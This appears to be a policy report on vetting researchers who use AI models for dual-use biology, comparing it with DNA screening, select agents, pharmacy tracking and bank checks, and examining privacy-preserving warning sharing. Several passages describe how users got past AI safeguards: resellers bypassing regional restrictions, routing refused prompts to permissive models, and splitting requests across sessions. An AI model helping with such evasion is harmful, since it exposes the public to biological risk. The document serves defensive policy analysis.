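This does not prove that the researchers wanted a weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that work like the chikungunya project has legitimate uses in developing vaccines and treatments, but Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes about risky research, believes that the only reason to do such work today is to threaten or cause harm. If informed people disagree this much about one project, a reviewer cannot infer someone's intent from their employer.

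The 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill, are the best-known case of a suspected insider. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax vaccine scientist at the US Army's infectious disease laboratory, had sent them alone. He died in 2008, before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. A National Research Council committee later found that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from.

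If the FBI was right, the sender would have passed any check of his identity, employer, training and official purpose. He also had access to the pathogen, which an outsider with a chatbot would still have to obtain. One disputed case can't establish how common such people are, but it shows why approved users should not get access to everything. Narrow scopes and continued monitoring limit what an insider can get from a model, and refusing the highest-risk requests from everyone protects against reviewers' worst mistakes. Feldman and colleagues concede that someone who probes slowly and carefully would still be hard to catch through monitoring.

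### Stolen and borrowed accounts

An attacker who cannot pass vetting may try to use the account of someone who has. Institutions can make this harder at login. Internet2's *A Roadmap to Be NIH Ready* describes how the US National Institutes of Health asks home institutions to verify users' identities and to require more than one proof of identity at login. Tying a credential to a device also helps, because a thief who has only the password cannot use it.

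These measures do not help if the owner cooperates. A researcher could lend her device to a friend, or cooperate under threat. In the chikungunya case, the user reached Claude through an intermediary platform that got around Anthropic's regional restrictions. After Anthropic banned the accounts, the platform's operator came back with new identities. A credential that depended on a real person and a confirmed employer would be harder to replace. But if the operator obtained even one, it could use that account to pass on questions from many hidden customers. Developers would have to look for signs of this, such as one virologist asking about 30 unrelated projects in several languages.

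The same platform redirected prompts that Claude rejected to models with more permissive safeguards. A shared revocation would not have stopped those requests if the other models answered them for the public. Vetting restricts access to an answer only if every developer whose model could give that answer requires vetting for it.

### Researchers whom vetting may fail

Wrongful rejections are unlikely to be spread evenly across applicants. Suppose the 5% average combines a 2% error rate for applicants from well-known institutions, who make up five-sixths of the total, with a 20% rate for everyone else. With five separate decisions, someone in the second group would probably be refused at least once, but would have only about a 0.03% chance of being refused all five times. A shared decision would shut out one in five of that group completely. A shared scheme therefore has to test its error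 rates for different kinds of applicant, since a low average could hide a high rate for one group.

Independent researchers are the clearest example, since current access programmes assume that an organisation backs each applicant. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider if it vets her and accepts responsibility for her work. They treat an institution's refusal to sponsor someone as a further sign of risk. That seems unfair, since a university may refuse simply because it would take on liability and get nothing in return.

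An independent issuer that accepted other kinds of evidence would be a better route. KYR-Bio's invented applicants include an independent researcher and a laboratory in the Global South that offers alternative evidence. Chew designed the system to narrow an unusual applicant's scope instead of rejecting her automatically. Feldman and colleagues see little reason for unaffiliated people to use tools that could design pandemic agents. Their view is persuasive for those tools, but much less so for help with a failed cell culture.

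Scientists in poorer countries may do safe work without having the documents to prove it. Wybitul warns that relying on certificates that are unavailable in some countries could exclude legitimate researchers, and he suggests manual approval in the meantime. Financial obstacles are fairly easy to remove. The international biosafety body IFBA charges eligible applicants from countries with limited resources $100 for a certification in managing biological risks and $75 to renew it, according to its *Apply and Take an Exam*. But a discount does not give a laboratory a biosafety committee or help a reviewer abroad judge an unfamiliar one.

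Sanctions are a different problem, because a developer may be legally unable to serve someone it would otherwise trust. Feldman and colleagues would exclude anyone on any of several US government lists, including those for sanctions, terrorism and export controls. Governments can also change the rules suddenly. DIGIT reports that American export controls, since lifted, restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A French virologist with a valid credential could have lost access for reasons unrelated to her work.

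If a shared issuer applied American restrictions before signing a credential, it would extend them to developers in countries that have no such rules. It would be better for the issuer to certify only the facts about the person, institution and project, and for each developer to apply its own country's law in its local checks. A scientist in a sanctioned country could then hold a credential that American companies must decline but others may accept. She would also know that she was refused because of her country, so appealing against the reviewer would be pointless.

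## What do other dual-use fields show?

DNA suppliers, pharmacies and banks have all had customers who were refused by one supplier and then tried another. AI developers now face the same questions: who writes the rule, who vets the customer, whether other suppliers learn of a refusal, and what obliges reluctant suppliers to take part. Some of the older arrangements have run for decades, so there is evidence about how well they work.

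### DNA synthesis: a voluntary rule

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Chan and colleagues describe this step as a natural place for a safeguard because it turns a digital sequence into a physical molecule, no matter how the sequence was designed. DNA synthesis is the closest precedent for AI refusals because DNA companies and AI developers serve largely the same scientists.

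Five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in November 2009 and adopted a common screening protocol. According to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, members compare every order with a database of regulated pathogens and at least one public sequence database. They also check the proteins the genes would produce. When the software finds a match, a human expert accepts the order, accepts it subject to further customer checks, or rejects it.

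Under the protocol, a member company can supply our virologist with a gene from a regulated virus only if it establishes that she works for a government, university, non-profit or industrial laboratory. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* quotes the protocol's requirement that the laboratory be "demonstrably engaged in legitimate research".

The consortium sets a common rule, but each company vets its own customers. A researcher who orders from three companies goes through three checks, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), an essay that staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for IFP, a Washington think tank. SecureDNA's exemption certificates could reduce this repetition, and Sentinel Bio is supporting work on a credential that both DNA suppliers and AI platforms would accept.

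In interviews with suppliers, *Screening State of Play* found that the IGSC's shared pathogen database saves members from building their own, and that newer companies learn from established ones when they write their screening policies. IGSC members were overrepresented among the interviewees, so the findings may overstate these benefits. Still, a small AI developer without virologists on staff could benefit from a shared refusal policy in the same way.

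By 2022 the IGSC had grown to 23 members. Before joining, companies had to show that they could screen orders, but nobody retested them afterwards, according to *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a paper from EBRC, an American research consortium. Testing companies only when they join would be a poor rule for AI developers, because their models' refusal rates can change within weeks.

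### When a DNA supplier refuses an order

The IGSC protocol encourages members to notify one another about problematic orders and customers, and the consortium has a reporting mechanism for this. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* reports that members rarely use it and suggests that they may be uncomfortable sharing sensitive customer information.

A customer whose order one company declines can therefore try another. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* calls this "venue shopping" and argues that guidelines focused on individual suppliers and orders will miss it. It proposes a network whose members could share such information without incurring liability, like one that American aviation companies use for safety data. The DNA industry's experience suggests that AI developers will need a channel for warnings, a reason to use it and some protection when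 they do.

The protocol does not bind companies outside the IGSC, and screening costs them money. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer's check on a customer cost $14.04, while a typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210. AI assistance reduced the cost of the check to $1.18 with similar or better accuracy. Even a cheap check brings the supplier little benefit, because the public gains most of the safety, and a company that skips it can charge less.

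Published and unpublished tests have found that screening across the industry is inadequate, although experts disputed the methods of one published study. Some companies that said they screened did not do it well enough. IFP concludes that two decades of voluntary measures have not achieved the necessary coverage or quality.

Nobody knows whether screening synthetic DNA orders has prevented an attack. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, which could mean that screening deters people, that few have tried, or that other obstacles stopped them. The same problem applies to AI refusals, because a refusal that prevents an attack leaves no visible event to count.

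### Why partial coverage can help

IFP argues that screening can be useful before every company does it, even if an attacker needs only one careless supplier. Its essay draws on a model, developed with the biosecurity expert Rocco Casagrande, of an attacker who may give up before ordering, find a supplier that does not screen, get past one that does, or get caught and try again. In the model, patchy screening achieves almost nothing, but the benefits rise rapidly once more than about 50% to 60% of suppliers screen. The essay sets a target of 80%.

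A simplified version shows why. Suppose an attacker picks suppliers at random, and those that screen catch 90% of dangerous orders. Each time a supplier catches him, there is a 50% chance that his attempts end, because the police find him or he gives up. If a share *c* of suppliers screen, the chance that a single order succeeds is *p* = 1 − 0.9*c*. The chance that he eventually succeeds is:

**S = p ÷ (p + 0.5 × (1 − p))**

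The denominator is the probability that an attempt succeeds plus the probability that he is stopped, because only those two results end his attempts. After any other result, he is in the same position as before.

| Share of suppliers that screen | Chance the attacker eventually succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 80% | 44% |
| 100% | 18% |

These figures assume that the attacker cannot tell which companies screen and that getting caught has consequences. If he knows which companies do not screen, he can order from one of them, and his chance of success is 100% unless every company screens. If getting caught has no consequences, he can keep ordering until something arrives.

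IFP therefore opposes publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because it wants attackers to be unsure which ones do. It compares screening with hidden radio trackers in cars. In American cities that introduced them, car theft fell sharply even though fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

Neither assumption holds well for public chatbots. A user can put a question to several models in a few minutes, and a refusal usually has no consequences for them. *BioTIER* publishes how often each model refuses. These figures help the public hold developers to account, but attackers can also use them to choose which model to try first. Partial coverage would therefore achieve less for AI refusals than for DNA orders, unless developers identify more of their users and follow up on the most serious refusals. It would work better within trusted access programmes,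 where a named person could lose access for making a suspicious request.

### The new American screening policy

American rules on DNA orders began as voluntary guidance, which the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published in 2010. In 2023 the department recommended that suppliers verify customers' identities and follow up on orders that contain "sequences of concern", and that customers keep records of such orders and of any transfer of the material to someone else (HHS 2023).

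The White House then tied research funding to screening, which had previously only been recommended. Its 2024 framework required recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that followed it, as ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains. Suppliers only had to declare that they complied. In May 2025 a new administration ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, and the replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, 15 months late.

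Under the new policy, federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA, and benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that certification requires suppliers to verify their customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years, and use screening software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST will also maintain the list of sequences of concern and test suppliers and software itself, so the government no longer has to rely on companies' own declarations.

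Funding recipients who violate the policy can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against her whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

This approach can influence suppliers that the US government does not regulate directly. IFP spoke to a German company that had adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) likewise argues that American market-access requirements could spread screening abroad without a treaty. Research funders could do something similar with AI by paying only for models from developers that meet a common minimum standard. That would give developers a commercial reason to join, although it would not affect an attacker who pays for his own subscription.

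The new policy also lets privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals buy from uncertified suppliers, so a supplier that serves only those customers has little reason to bear the cost of certification. A future administration can change the policy, and NIST's work depends on funding.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Joshua, Janika and Tessa (2026) welcomed the policy on behalf of Sentinel Bio but warned that advances in AI and laboratory technique could make screening less robust than they had hoped. They are also looking for ways to report signs of misuse to the police, and they consider such reporting an increasingly important complement to refusals and access controls.

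### Laws still pending

Two bills in Congress would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January, would direct the commerce department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools (National Law Review, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, 2026). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both were still pending in mid-November, and NTI wanted the sponsors to combine them into one bill for the Congress that begins in January 2027.

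California has considered its own bill. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion article in The Scientist, credits the state for acting but warns that customers could easily avoid rules that differ from state to state. AI developers would face the same difficulty if states wrote different refusal rules, since one model usually serves users across the country.

Neither Britain nor the European Union had a screening mandate in force when IFP surveyed the field in June 2026. The British government had named mandatory screening a priority, and the EU's Biotech Act, a largely deregulatory package, included screening as a security measure. New Zealand had also introduced legislation.

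IFP cites a British cost-benefit analysis that found mandatory screening would return £3.50 for every £1 spent, a net benefit of £150 million a year over 20 years. Nearly all of that benefit comes from pandemics that screening would prevent, so the result depends heavily on how likely the analysts thought such a pandemic was.

National laws are more effective because the DNA synthesis market is concentrated. IFP counts roughly 200 companies worldwide that make gene-length DNA, with about 70% of them in China, the US and the EU. A few governments could therefore regulate most of these companies, provided China is one of them. Few companies build the most capable AI models too, but a company that publishes a model's parameters cannot control who runs it afterwards, whereas a DNA supplier has to make and ship every order itself.

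### The June 2026 letter

On 4 June 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Meta's chief AI officer, asked Congress in an open letter to make DNA synthesis screening mandatory. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) helped organise the letter and published it as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NSCEB (2026), a congressional commission on biotechnology, counted 69 signatories that week, and more signed later.

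The signatories want suppliers to check sequences and verify customers before shipping, and to keep records so that investigators can trace an order that got through, even when no single sequence looked dangerous. The letter calls the evidence on AI's current biological risk "genuinely mixed" and says that the case for screening does not depend on any particular view of AI.

Executives of several DNA companies also signed, including the chair of the IGSC's board. They were asking the government to regulate their own industry, which makes sense for companies that already pay for screening and compete with others that do not. Such companies also stand to gain from rules that suit their existing systems. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes its rules to its own advantage, among the risks of screening legislation.

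The letter shows that rival AI developers can publicly support the same biosecurity rule. But agreeing required little of them, because the new duties would fall on DNA suppliers and the letter contains no commitment about what the developers' own models should refuse. A strict AI developer is in much the same position as a DNA supplier that screens, because both lose business to more permissive competitors when they turn customers away. If that is a good reason to make DNA screening mandatory, it is also a reason to consider a legal minimum for how AI developers handle the most dangerous requests, where the evidence of harm is sufficient.

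Mandatory screening of DNA orders would also help when refusals fail. A person who obtains dangerous instructions from a permissive model may still need to order DNA, and the supplier can check the order and the customer.

### Cybersecurity: separate programmes for the same defenders

AI developers have their own precedent in cybersecurity, where a defender and an attacker may look for the same flaw in the same program. OpenAI started its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identities to get fewer refusals on security work, and companies can request access for whole teams. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April with selected organisations that build or defend widely used software.

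Each company writes its own rules and chooses its own participants. Neither has announced that it accepts the other's approvals, refuses a common set of requests, or tells the other when it rejects an applicant. A security researcher who fails one company's checks can apply to the other, just as a biologist can.

OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, unlike its biology routes, admits individuals, so an independent security researcher can start by verifying her identity. Identity checks alone would be too weak for dual-use virology, but they could support a tier with more access than the public has and less than institutional researchers have.

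The reasoning behind early access for defenders applies less well to biology. A trusted company that finds a software flaw first can distribute a fix before attackers find it. Nobody can patch the human immune system that way, and IFP points out that even in the fastest vaccine rollout in history, for Covid-19, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage. A head start for vaccine researchers is valuable, but developers cannot assume that it will make a dangerous capability safe to release a few months later.

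Both programmes are too new to show whether vetting keeps attackers out. Faced with a similar problem in another field, the same companies again built separate systems.

### Select agents: a licence to hold the material

The US select agent programme is much stricter. Federal law requires laboratories to register before they possess any listed pathogen or toxin, and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. A registered laboratory may send a listed agent only to another registered laboratory, and officials must approve the transfer first.

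A laboratory that the government refuses to register has no lawful American supplier. This is the strongest form of shared refusal described here. It works because one authority decides, every supplier must follow the decision, and violations can be crimes.

The programme still depends on laboratories following their own procedures. In 2015 the US defence department discovered that an Army facility in Utah had for years been shipping live anthrax that was supposed to be dead. Nearly 200 laboratories had received it, directly or through others. A safeguard can fail for technical reasons even when recipients and staff pass every check, which is another reason to test AI safeguards even after users have been vetted.

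Strict licensing can also make research more expensive. In a 2010 *PNAS* analysis, Dias and colleagues examined research on anthrax and Ebola before and after Congress tightened the rules. They found no sign that the rules had driven scientists out of the field overall, but funding per published paper had risen two- to fivefold. Total funding grew rapidly over the same period, so the rules may not explain the whole increase. A similar burden would be hard to justify for every biologist who wanted an AI model's help with a virus, but it could be proportionate for a few dozen projects on the most dangerous topics.

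### Pseudoephedrine: a block that follows the buyer

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant that can also be used to make methamphetamine. A 2005 federal law moved it behind the pharmacy counter, required buyers to show identification, and limited how much each person could buy. When pharmacies kept separate paper logbooks, a buyer could reach the limit at one and then buy more at another.

Many states require pharmacies to use a shared electronic system called NPLEx. A pharmacist enters the buyer's details, and the system adds up that person's purchases at all participating pharmacies. If the sale would exceed the limit, the pharmacist sees an instruction to refuse it. The buyer gets the same answer at any of them, without any pharmacist judging whether she is suspicious.

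The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that tracking systems helped to enforce purchase limits and gave police useful leads, but had not reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories that police found. Producers recruited groups of people who each bought a legal amount. The equivalent in AI would be a user who spreads requests over many accounts so that none attracts attention.

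Stricter rules did more to reduce local production. Oregon and Mississippi required a prescription, and the same agency concluded that this requirement appeared to have contributed to a fall in the number of laboratories. The requirement also meant that people with colds had to see a doctor, and Oregon dropped it in 2022.

A 2014 study by Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found that the states' restrictions on over-the-counter sales reduced the number of laboratories by about 36% but had no detectable effect on methamphetamine use. Large producers in Mexico, who did not depend on American pharmacies, continued to supply the market, so the shared block moved production elsewhere more than it reduced supply. Reducing the number of home laboratories was still worthwhile, because they cause fires and poison the people living nearby.

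An earlier intervention had a larger but brief effect. In 1995 the US government shut down two large suppliers of methamphetamine ingredients. Dobkin and Nicosia found in 2009 that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%, but the price returned to its previous level within four months and purity nearly recovered within 18. Closing off a major source can work well until buyers find another, and a chatbot user can find another chatbot far more quickly than a drug producer can find another supplier.

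### Banking: shared suspicion and lost accounts

Besides checking their customers, banks report suspicious activity to the government and can share some suspicions with each other. Feldman and colleagues, whose vetting scheme borrows from bank checks, want AI companies to share information too. A company that revokes a user's access for misuse would add that person or institution to a registry that other companies can consult. Otherwise, they argue, the user can move to another company, and the first company may hesitate to revoke access.

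Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks share information with each other about customers they suspect of money laundering or terrorist financing, provided the banks register with the Treasury's financial crimes bureau. The law protects them from being sued over the sharing if they follow the rules on securing and using the information. A bank that receives a warning may consider it when deciding whether to open or keep an account, but it makes its own decision.

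Participation is voluntary, so a suspicion reaches other banks only if the first bank shares it and the others have registered. This is much weaker than the block on pseudoephedrine sales, but it suits the evidence better, because a bank's suspicion may be wrong, whereas a pharmacy system can add up the boxes someone has bought. An AI developer's suspicion about a virologist's questions may also be wrong, so a shared warning should prompt another company to review the user rather than ban them automatically.

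The wider system of bank checks has stopped little of the money it was meant to stop. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize or freeze around 0.2% of the money laundered worldwide. This figure understates the value of the checks because it leaves out crimes they deterred and cases that bank records helped to solve. But it shows that an industry can check almost every customer and still intercept only a tiny share of what it is looking for.

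Rules against money laundering have also harmed lawful customers. Banks face penalties if they serve a criminal, but rarely if they turn away an honest person, so they have reason to avoid anyone who looks risky. The Government Accountability Office estimated in 2018 that 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 because of money-laundering risks. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, two-thirds of American non-profits that worked abroad reported difficulties with banks, such as delayed transfers.

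AI developers would have a similar incentive. An attack involving an approved user could ruin a company, while a rejected scientist in a poorer country has little power to complain. Market pressure alone is therefore unlikely to make developers count the honest people a shared scheme turns away or hear their appeals.

### What carries over to AI answers

| Field | Who sets the rule | Who vets | Does one refusal reach other suppliers? | What binds outsiders | Evidence |
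|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DNA synthesis** | The IGSC for its members; US government for federally funded buyers | Each supplier | Rarely | In the US, conditions on research funding | Gaps in voluntary screening; effect on attacks unknown |
| **AI for cybersecurity** | Each developer | Each developer | No announced arrangement | No shared rule | Too early to judge |
| **Select agents** | US government | Government officials and the FBI | Yes, for all lawful transfers | Criminal law | Tight control of transfers, with serious accidents and higher research costs |
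| **Pseudoephedrine** | Federal and state governments | Pharmacies check identity and quantity | Yes, where pharmacies share a system | Federal limits and state law | Enforced limits, but buyers and producers found other routes |
| **Banking** | Governments | Each bank | Only if banks choose to share | Legal duty to check customers; sharing is voluntary | Few funds seized; lawful customers lost accounts |

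The strictest of these systems control things that officials can count. An inspector can compare a laboratory's freezer with its inventory, and a pharmacy can limit how many boxes a customer buys. Counting does not help with AI answers, because an attacker may need only one copy and can share it without losing it, and the developer cannot get it back. Purchase limits and transfer permits therefore have no close equivalent, and developers have to withhold a harmful answer before the user receives it.

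Records still help to trace someone after a mistake. The new American policy requires DNA suppliers to keep them for at least eight years, while Anthropic by default keeps data from its Mythos models for 30 days. A biological project can last much longer than that, so a developer might delete evidence before anyone knew to investigate. Developers could keep only the highest-risk requests for longer, which would reveal less about ordinary research than keeping everything.

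A DNA synthesis company can hold a suspicious order while an expert examines it, because the customer already expects to wait for delivery. Chatbot users expect an answer in seconds, so AI developers need software to handle most requests as they arrive. Developers can still use experts to approve people and projects in advance and to review serious alerts afterwards.

The IGSC's division of work, in which companies share a list of restricted material but each makes its own decisions, would suit AI developers well. They could adopt it without waiting for a law, and could avoid one of its main weaknesses by retesting members regularly. Its other main weakness is harder to avoid, because a voluntary agreement doesn't bind a capable company that refuses to join. In DNA synthesis, the companies that already screened orders eventually asked the government to require screening by everyone.

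## Can developers share warnings about users and protect privacy?

Developers already tell one another about new methods of misuse without identifying anyone. Privacy becomes a serious problem when a warning identifies a particular user, because the developer rarely knows whether that user intends harm.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share now

In March 2025, the largest American AI developers agreed to share some safety information through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, members may share information about threats, weaknesses in models (such as "jailbreaks" that bypass safeguards), and worrying capabilities (such as the ability to help develop biological weapons). The agreement is voluntary, and only members receive the information.

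It is unclear whether the agreement covers individual accounts. The examples of threats include "potential threat actors", who can be individual people, but the category concerns attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Someone who jailbreaks a model to get a dangerous answer probably fits that description, but a paying customer whose ordinary questions worry a reviewer may not. The Forum's public descriptions do not mention names, email addresses or account records. The full agreement is not public, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

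Members have so far shared mostly technical information. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Members have also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for dual-use prompts in biology and cybersecurity.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, lists the purposes for which members may use shared information. These include "threat actor profiling" and better detection of misuse, but the list does not mention restricting or closing a customer's account. A developer that wanted to act on a warning about one virologist would therefore need clearer rules than the Forum has published.

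The Forum is also drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. The rating depends on how much a technique helps an attacker and how easily others could find and use it, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The draft covers cyberattacks, but a biology version would let developers mark a warning as urgent without describing any user.

### Five scientists and an uncertain threat

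The five cases that Anthropic reported in September show what a more personal warning might contain. Anthropic investigated the chikungunya grant application and then shared its findings with affected AI companies and government authorities (*Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, 2026). Such a warning could describe the proposed work, the research institute and the intermediary platform.

At least one warning about biological misuse has therefore passed between developers. Anthropic does not say whether the warning included account details or went through the Forum. The platform's operator was back within days, so even a warning that reached every developer would have needed quick updates.

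Anthropic did not publicly name the institutions or countries involved. It described the people as working scientists, did not claim that they intended harm, and said that identifying them could put them in danger. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told The New York Times that users do not openly announce plans to build a biological weapon.

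Two of the cases involved venoms and toxins. The researchers described largely medical aims, such as new painkillers, but similar methods could produce harmful compounds. One researcher asked Claude to keep the identities of certain agents vague in progress reports. The researcher could have been hiding weapons work or protecting unpublished results. Anthropic banned these users for evading its regional restrictions, which it could establish without deciding what they intended. A good warning would likewise list what the developer observed separately from what it suspects.

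A warning could also implicate the wrong people. In another case, an account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, one of whom used Claude to write a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. If Anthropic had reported the account as belonging to one dangerous virologist, it would have attributed that application to all the reseller's customers.

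A user's affiliation is also a weak reason to warn other developers. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### From patterns to full conversations

Developers can choose how much to disclose. The table starts with the least intrusive option.

| What a developer shares | Example | What the recipient can do | Risk to users |
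|---|---|---|---|
| **Pattern** | Resellers are sending refused virology requests to other models | Improve its own detection | Very low |
| **Incident summary** | A researcher hid his location while planning risky work on a virus | Look for similar cases | Colleagues in a small field may recognise him |
| **Hashed identifier** | A scrambled version of his email address | Check whether he is a customer | Marks a person as suspicious without giving the evidence |
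| **Account record** | His name, employer, payment details and network addresses | Find linked accounts | May expose colleagues who share a network or card |
| **Full conversation** | His prompts, files and the model's answers | Judge the evidence for itself | Reveals unpublished research and other people's data |

Developers should share patterns and incident summaries by default, since these help others find misuse and leave each company to investigate its own users. They could also share details of a reseller's servers. When Anthropic disrupted a network of deceptive dating apps, it published web domains and a network address that it believed the operators controlled. Blocking a reseller's servers inconveniences its customers without accusing any of them.

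Software can share some attack patterns automatically. *BinaryShield* (2025) converts a malicious prompt into a short fingerprint that another service can use to recognise similar attacks. The fingerprint is designed to prevent anyone from reconstructing the original prompt. The method targets prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions and has few honest uses. In virology, however, a fingerprint of an attacker's question could match the questions of many honest virologists.

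### Why a hashed email address is not anonymous

A hash function turns a piece of text into a string of characters of fixed length. The same email address always gives the same string, so two developers can compare strings instead of addresses. The function is hard to reverse, but anyone can hash a guessed address and check whether the strings match. A company with five billion email addresses could check them all this way. One consumer graphics card can compute billions of hashes per second with common hash functions, so the search might take only seconds.

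Developers could add a secret piece of text, called a salt, to each address before hashing it, so that outsiders could no longer test guesses at the addresses. But the hashes match only if all the developers use the same salt, which lets every participant test guesses. A recipient can identify its own customers without guessing, because it already has their addresses and the exchange is meant to find them.

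Hashed addresses also work badly against people who hide their identity. The reseller in the orthopoxvirus case registered with a randomly generated address shortly before using the account. If it used a different address at each company, its hashes would never match, while those of an honest virologist who uses her university address everywhere always would. Developers could instead hash passport or payment card numbers, which are harder to replace, but they would have to collect more sensitive data, and those numbers can also be guessed.

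### Comparing lists without revealing them

Private set intersection lets two developers find the accounts they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Suppose developer A has flagged Ana, Ben and Chen, and developer B's customers are Ben, Dina and Eli. Both developers use the same public rule to turn each email address into a number, and Ben's is 4.

Each developer also chooses a secret number: A chooses 3 and B chooses 5. To mask a customer's number, a developer raises that number to the power of its own secret number, divides the result by 23 and keeps the remainder. A masks Ben's number, 4, by calculating 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18 when divided by 23.

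A sends its masked list to B in random order, and B masks those numbers again with its own secret. B also sends its masked list to A. A masks that list again and returns it in the same order, so B knows which result belongs to which customer.

| Account | Starting number | After its developer's mask | After both masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (A's list) | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| **Ben (A's list)** | 4 | 18 | **3** |
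| Chen (A's list) | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| **Ben (B's list)** | 4 | 12 | **3** |
| Dina (B's list) | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Eli (B's list) | 9 | 8 | 6 |

Ben ends up as 3 on both lists because the order of the masks makes no difference: (4³)⁵ = (4⁵)³. B learns that A has flagged Ben and two other people, but not who the other two are. A learns only how many customers B entered. Real systems use enormous numbers because anyone could break this example by trying every possible secret.

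The method hides everyone except Ben. B learns that A flagged him, just as if A had sent his name, but not why. B could cheat by entering the addresses of people who are not its customers, such as every virologist at a rival laboratory, to find out whether A suspects them. Developers would need to limit the number of comparisons and let an auditor check the lists. Users who change addresses would remain a problem.

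### Credentials that reveal one fact

In a trusted access programme, a developer may only need to know that a user is approved for virology work. Selective disclosure lets the user prove this without revealing the rest of her credential, such as her name, employer or project.

In simple versions, a user shows the same signature from the issuer each time, so developers that compare records can recognise her. More advanced versions use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that she holds a valid signature without revealing it. Her device makes a new proof for each visit, and developers cannot tell from the proofs that two visits came from the same person.

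This would stop five companies from combining their records to reconstruct her unpublished research, but it would also stop them from noticing someone who had divided a harmful project among them. *Magnet* (2026) examines the same problem within a single service, where an attacker requests harmless-looking parts in separate conversations. A detector that judges each conversation alone will miss the attack, so the paper tests methods that use the user's history across sessions. Doing this across developers would require linking the user's accounts, which the most private credentials are designed to prevent.

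| What the user shows | What developers can link | Who could notice a project split between developers |
|---|---|---|
| The same pseudonym everywhere | All her requests, if they combine their records | The developers together |
| A different pseudonym at each developer | Her requests to one developer | The issuer, if it can link the pseudonyms and developers report concerns |
| A new proof on every visit | Nothing from the credential itself | Nobody, using the credential |

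Giving each user a different pseudonym at each developer is the best compromise. Each developer can still monitor behaviour on its own service. After a human review, it could send the issuer the pseudonyms of users it was seriously concerned about. If two developers reported the same person, the issuer would tell both.

This would miss an attacker if no single developer saw enough to be worried. To catch that attacker, developers would have to pool the ordinary requests of every approved scientist, which is too great an intrusion for the sake of a few possible attackers. The credential issuer would also become a target for hackers, because it could link the pseudonyms. It could reduce that risk by splitting the linking key with an independent body, so that neither could identify a user on its own. None of this helps with public users, who have no credential.

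### Data protection law

Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual requests affects privacy more directly than monitoring model training, and that the law on monitoring requests is less developed than the technology. Existing privacy laws still apply and differ from place to place.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers information about anyone who can reasonably be identified. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data under a pseudonym may not count as personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the person it describes. This ruling would rarely help developers share warnings, because a developer that matches a hashed address to its own customer has identified that customer.

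A developer needs a legal basis to share such data, most plausibly its "legitimate interests". It would have to show that sharing was necessary and that the user's rights did not outweigh the benefit. If a description of the pattern would be enough, the developer would struggle to justify sending an address. The GDPR has stricter rules for data about criminal offences, which could apply to an accusation of weapons work. It also restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the EU.

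It also limits fully automated decisions with serious effects on people. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if lenders rely heavily on it. A shared risk score that led other developers to close accounts might face the same limits.

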